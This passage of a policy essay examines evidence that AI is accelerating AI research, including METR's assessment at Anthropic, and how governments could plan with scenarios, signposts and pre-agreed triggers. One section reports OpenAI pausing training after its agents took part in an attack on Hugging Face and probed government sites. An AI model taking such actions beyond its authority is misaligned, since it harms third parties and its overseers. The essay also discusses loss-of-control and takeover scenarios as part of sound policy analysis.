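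Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough comparison with Anthropic, whose engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive after its models' ECI scores rose by 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower still. They also think the figure is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

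The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9 per cent figure, by contrast, is only about 40 per cent short of the threshold. Much of a gap like this can come from how far one trusts what the engineers say about their productivity. If AI had made them only 1.4 times as productive, the gain would be about 2 per cent a point, and the loop would need to be roughly seven times stronger.

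### What the companies report

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the companies that are automating their own research. They know the most about this automation, but they also want to impress investors and recruits.

OpenAI published a chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI each day. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, it shows spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure what OpenAI puts into research. They don't show whether someone who spends $600 a day on AI is getting far more done or running the same experiment with more expensive tools.

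Anthropic has published measures that are closer to results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean better research, especially if AI writes longer code than people do. Anthropic also compared its model's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

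None of this amounts to full automation. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It adds that frontier companies do not report systematically on how much of their research AI performs or how many improvements come from its ideas.

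As recently as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. An outside assessment soon gave a different impression.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

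The team was confident that Anthropic had not simply sped up the growth of its computing power for training. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following year.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would appear first. The team also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

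Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model. If research effort had really doubled, it would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold provided the newer model was less than five ECI points better, because growth of 15 per cent per point compounds to a doubling over five points. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and employee productivity is only one part of research effort. If people's time were the main constraint, staff who are 12 times as productive would presumably have more than doubled the pace of progress.

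Acceleration can also have causes other than automation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models progressed two to three times as fast as others. A twofold acceleration therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR relies partly on evidence the public can't see when it attributes the acceleration to AI.

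The assessment is still the best evidence available, because METR had access that other outsiders lacked and published findings that were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. It supports the claim that AI has substantially accelerated research at one company. It is still unclear whether the acceleration can sustain itself, because r could be below 1 even while AI speeds up research.

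### Scenarios age faster

Britain prepared its first AI scenarios for the Bletchley Park summit but did not publish the full set until more than 17 months after the summit. Over 17 months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 19-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold. These figures only illustrate how much the rate matters, but both doubling times are plausible for time horizons. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

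The measurements are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate. At the recent rate, an error that large equals about three and a half months of progress. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes, so a department should not rewrite its plans every time a new model beats the trend.

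Scenarios go out of date sooner when AI progress speeds up. If a set of scenarios is outdated after two years at the old rate of progress, it will be outdated after one year if the rate doubles. Annual updates would then keep the scenarios only as current as updates every two years did before. If progress kept accelerating, the scenarios would be further out of date at each annual update.

GO-Science partly avoids this by describing which tasks people will still do better than AI in 2030, rather than how particular models perform. This helps because some findings stay valid as models change. A person who loses a career at 50 will need an income whether the cause is a model from 2027 or one from 2029. But the date they need it could change by years, and a finance ministry needs to know that date as much as the finding itself.

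### Uncertainties that move together

Morphological analysis can include uncertainties that depend on one another. GO-Science, for example, generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. But rules about which outcomes fit together give little information about how fast one change causes another.

If a company has a three-month lead over its rivals and everyone's progress triples in speed, keeping that three-month lead gives it as large an advantage in capability as a nine-month lead would have given before. The speed of progress therefore affects how unevenly capability is distributed. Safety researchers also have a third of the time to study each generation of models, which affects security, and governments have less time to negotiate before one of them is far ahead. If governments agree to limit training, capability grows more slowly again.

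The British scenarios give each of six uncertainties a single score for 2030. Two worlds could therefore have the same scores even if one had been adapting to powerful AI for three years and the other had first seen it only six months before. A retraining scheme might be working in the first world but not yet have opened its first course in the second.

Dependence between events also affects how much a government should spend. Suppose it estimates a 30 per cent chance of very rapid AI progress and a 20 per cent chance of a serious loss of control. The chance of both would be 6 per cent if the two were independent, but 15 per cent if rapid progress raised the chance of losing control to 50 per cent. Departments that assessed the dangers separately would underestimate the chance of all departments needing emergency money at once.

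A country may also move from one scenario to another. Even in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI speeds up AI R&D without fully automating it. A research breakthrough could move either of them towards Take-Off, the only scenario in which automation brings rapid self-improvement. GO-Science warns that a slowdown could leave institutions more easily surprised by a later breakthrough. In a useful exercise, officials would start in Slow Burn in 2029 and be told halfway through that AI research no longer requires people. They would then find out which of their plans for slow AI progress had made rapid progress harder to manage.

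### Signposts inside companies

Automated research would show up first in AI companies' internal models, which a government cannot observe the way it can count unemployed people or measure a river.

METR's estimate included several models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the assessment, argues that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing one large jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading does not fit once the internal models are included. A department that relies on public benchmarks may therefore learn of an acceleration months late, and the delay does the most harm when progress is fastest.

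Companies' own reports do not solve this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated R&D and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. In a fuller version of the review, METR notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

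Even researchers who study the subject rely on company figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own progress, alongside economic research on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

Some signs of progress appear outside the companies. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* suggests watching cyber-attack and cyber-defence capabilities, which might reveal rapid progress before benchmarks do. This is practical because governments already have agencies that understand cyber-attacks. But cyber tasks have checkable results, and AI could improve quickly at such tasks without becoming much better at other work. Cyber capabilities would therefore be a better signpost for a security agency than for a ministry that plans hospital staffing.

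### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because companies and governments may act on it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public prediction about society can be correct even if people react to it, provided the forecaster knows how they will react and their reactions vary smoothly with the forecast.

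Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by 2028 if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also that for every ten points in a published forecast, worried governments reduce that chance by five points. A forecast of 60 per cent would then be wrong, because governments would respond by lowering the chance to 30 per cent. The accurate forecast would be 40 per cent, since governments would lower the chance by 20 points, to 40 per cent.

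Now suppose that governments ignore any forecast below 50 per cent, which leaves the chance at 60 per cent, and respond to any forecast of 50 per cent or more with strict limits that cut the chance to 10 per cent. No public forecast can then be right, because every forecast is either too low or too high. Real governments often behave more like this, doing nothing until something forces them to act.

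Scenarios can change behaviour even though they have no probabilities. For example, an American company or the Chinese government can read a British policy-off scenario and react to it. But because the scenario has no probability, nobody can show that the reaction made it wrong.

### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known example. It describes a fictional American company that automates its own research in 2027 and soon develops superintelligence. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the scenario drew interest from AI researchers. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it.

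In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal argued that the model behind the forecast's dates assumed accelerating growth with little justification. In the equation above, this means assuming that r is above 1 without testing whether it is. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society, objected that presenting a frightening outcome as hard to avoid could make it more likely. Readers in government might conclude that a race with China was inevitable and prepare to win it.

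AI 2027 was meant to prompt the opposite reaction, and it is hard to tell which occurred. American companies were competing before the story appeared, and nobody has identified a company that sped up because of it. thezvi regards METR's finding as several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. That weakens the criticism that the story's pace was far too fast, but does not show whether the later steps will follow. The comparison is inexact, because AI 2027 tracks how much faster algorithms improve, while METR's headline figure comes from benchmark scores.

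### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 are a better guide to what makes companies slow down. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The company's agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported a further pause.

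OpenAI paused in response to incidents rather than a scenario it had read about them. Earlier warnings may have made pausing seem more reasonable, but the public evidence does not show that they did. RAND's researchers had expected American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and the pauses fit that expectation.

Calls for a wider slowdown also show how differently people react to similar evidence, so a forecaster would have to predict their reactions as well as the technology. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

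These pauses make the feedback harder to measure. If progress slows in 2027, officials won't know immediately whether it slowed because r was below 1 or because companies paused work. To find out, they would need to know how long each pause lasted and which work it covered.

### AI 2040 as a plan

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what its authors think governments should do. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the authors expect that, without such a plan, AI research could be fully automated around 2030 and lead to superintelligence. They put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent.

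Plan A goes roughly like this:

- In 2029, the United States and China agree to pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones.
- By 2030, most countries join a consortium that manages AI development and makes research transparent.
- From 2030 to 2035, the consortium limits AI to the level of top human experts. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85 per cent of all work, and each American receives a dividend of about $1 million a year.
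- Until 2039, the limit stays in place while researchers learn to train AI that is reliably honest and to check that it is.
- From 2040, governments relax the limit and allow superintelligence once they are satisfied that it is safe.

This is close to backcasting and gives officials something to work towards, which AI 2027's slower ending did less fully. It cannot serve as a policy-off scenario because it already assumes a policy, the agreement between the United States and China.

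The plan also has a timing problem. thezvi says a simple extrapolation from METR's findings would put full self-improvement less than a year away. Such extrapolations are unreliable, but if this one were even roughly right, an agreement in 2029 would come too late. A more useful version would tie the pause to an event, such as the automation of most AI research, and include a way to reach agreement early.

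### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a commitment to take a particular action if a signpost reaches a particular level. Participants in Canada's security workshop asked for triggers, and the main argument for them is speed. In the model with r at 1.2, the first five doublings take 15 months and the next five only 8. A government that takes six months after the fifth doubling to decide whether it has seen enough would use up most of those 8 months. With r at 0.8, the second five doublings would take four and a half years.

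Triggers also address part of the problem that Grunberg and Modigliani identified. A government that acts when a forecast passes 50 per cent can make every public forecast wrong. If it acts on a measured event instead, forecasters can predict the event and the response without guessing how ministers will react to the forecast.

It is hard to write a trigger that works with uncertain measurements. Suppose a government had agreed to act when AI progress reached twice its earlier rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required action once the interval included a doubling would have applied, but a rule based on the central estimate or one that required near certainty would not. Ministers who had agreed only on "twice the rate" would start arguing about which rule to use just when the trigger was supposed to save time.

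Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company has a conflict of interest when it sets the threshold, holds the data and decides whether it has crossed the line, so outside judges would be better placed to decide.

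False alarms matter too, so the response should match the strength of the evidence. The following triggers are invented, but they show how a government could begin with cheap, reversible actions:

| Event | Who confirms it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at one leading company stays at least 1.5 times its earlier rate for six months | Outside assessors with access to internal models | The central team revises its scenarios within six weeks |
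| Two companies reach twice their earlier rate | The national AI safety institute | Departments retest their largest programmes, and ministers prepare emergency income support |
| AI runs most research at a leading company without human direction | Assessors based in the company | Heads of government begin talks they have already prepared |
| Fewer than 60 per cent of displaced office workers find a job within a year | The statistics office | Emergency income support begins |

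The last row does not depend on company data. It would protect people even if the central team completely misjudged AI research, but it would take effect only after the damage had started. Each row also needs a budget and someone with the authority to carry out the response, or the trigger will only lead to another discussion.

A measure can also become less reliable once decisions depend on it. A company that wanted to avoid a trigger could withhold its best model from testing, or reclassify work so that humans appeared to direct it. Using several measures and letting assessors choose what to inspect both make this harder.

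### Shorter update cycles

A central team could revise its scenarios every six months instead of every few years, but departments cannot change their budgets or training programmes that often. If each edition changed the scenarios completely, the health department might still be working from the spring edition while the Treasury used the autumn one, and they would no longer share a baseline.

One solution is to update some parts of the scenarios more often than others. The scenarios' names, basic logic and implications for people's lives could stay the same for several years. A short annex, updated every three or six months, could give the latest time horizons, the estimated pace at each company and the dates by which each scenario might arrive. Departments would have to retest a programme only if a change in the annex affected it. A cyber-defence plan might need retesting every quarter,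 while a plan for school buildings might not need it for years.

When scenarios are updated in fast cycles, a public dialogue that takes several months to recruit and run cannot inform every edition. It could still examine questions that change slowly, such as how much disruption people would accept in return for faster medical progress, and which services they would want a person to provide. Members of the public could also help choose triggers, since they may have firm views on how many job losses should prompt income support.

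Shorter planning cycles have limited value without better information. Revising scenarios more often using the same public benchmarks would mostly add noise, since a single new model can shift the trend and later prove to be an exception.

### Access to company data

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could release, the most important being the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Planners would learn far more from that share than from counts of lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. This would be cheap, and the answers would show whether managers thought a shortage of staff or of computing power for experiments was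 holding research back. An experiment that gave teams randomly chosen amounts of each would provide better evidence but cost much more.

Companies have reasons to refuse to disclose this kind of information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. This argument is self-interested but may still be right, because in a competitive industry a detailed account of how to accelerate research could strengthen the feedback that the assessment was meant to monitor.

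A government could let cleared assessors see the details and publish only their conclusions. METR did something similar by stating when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Departments could not examine the reasoning themselves, so they would have to trust the assessors, much as they trust intelligence agencies. Using assessors from more than one institution would make mistakes easier to find.

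Voluntary access also has gaps. METR studied one company that had invited it in, but a company with something to hide might not. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so Britain, Canada and Finland have limited power to demand their records. Those three governments could make access a condition of large government contracts, or share the work with the American authorities if they were willing.

Until such arrangements exist, planners have to act on weak evidence. The safest actions are those that help whatever r turns out to be, such as training assessors, preparing a payment system that can expand quickly and deciding who may order a company to stop. These take months or years, so in the fast version of the model, a government that waited until it could measure r accurately would have too little time left for them.
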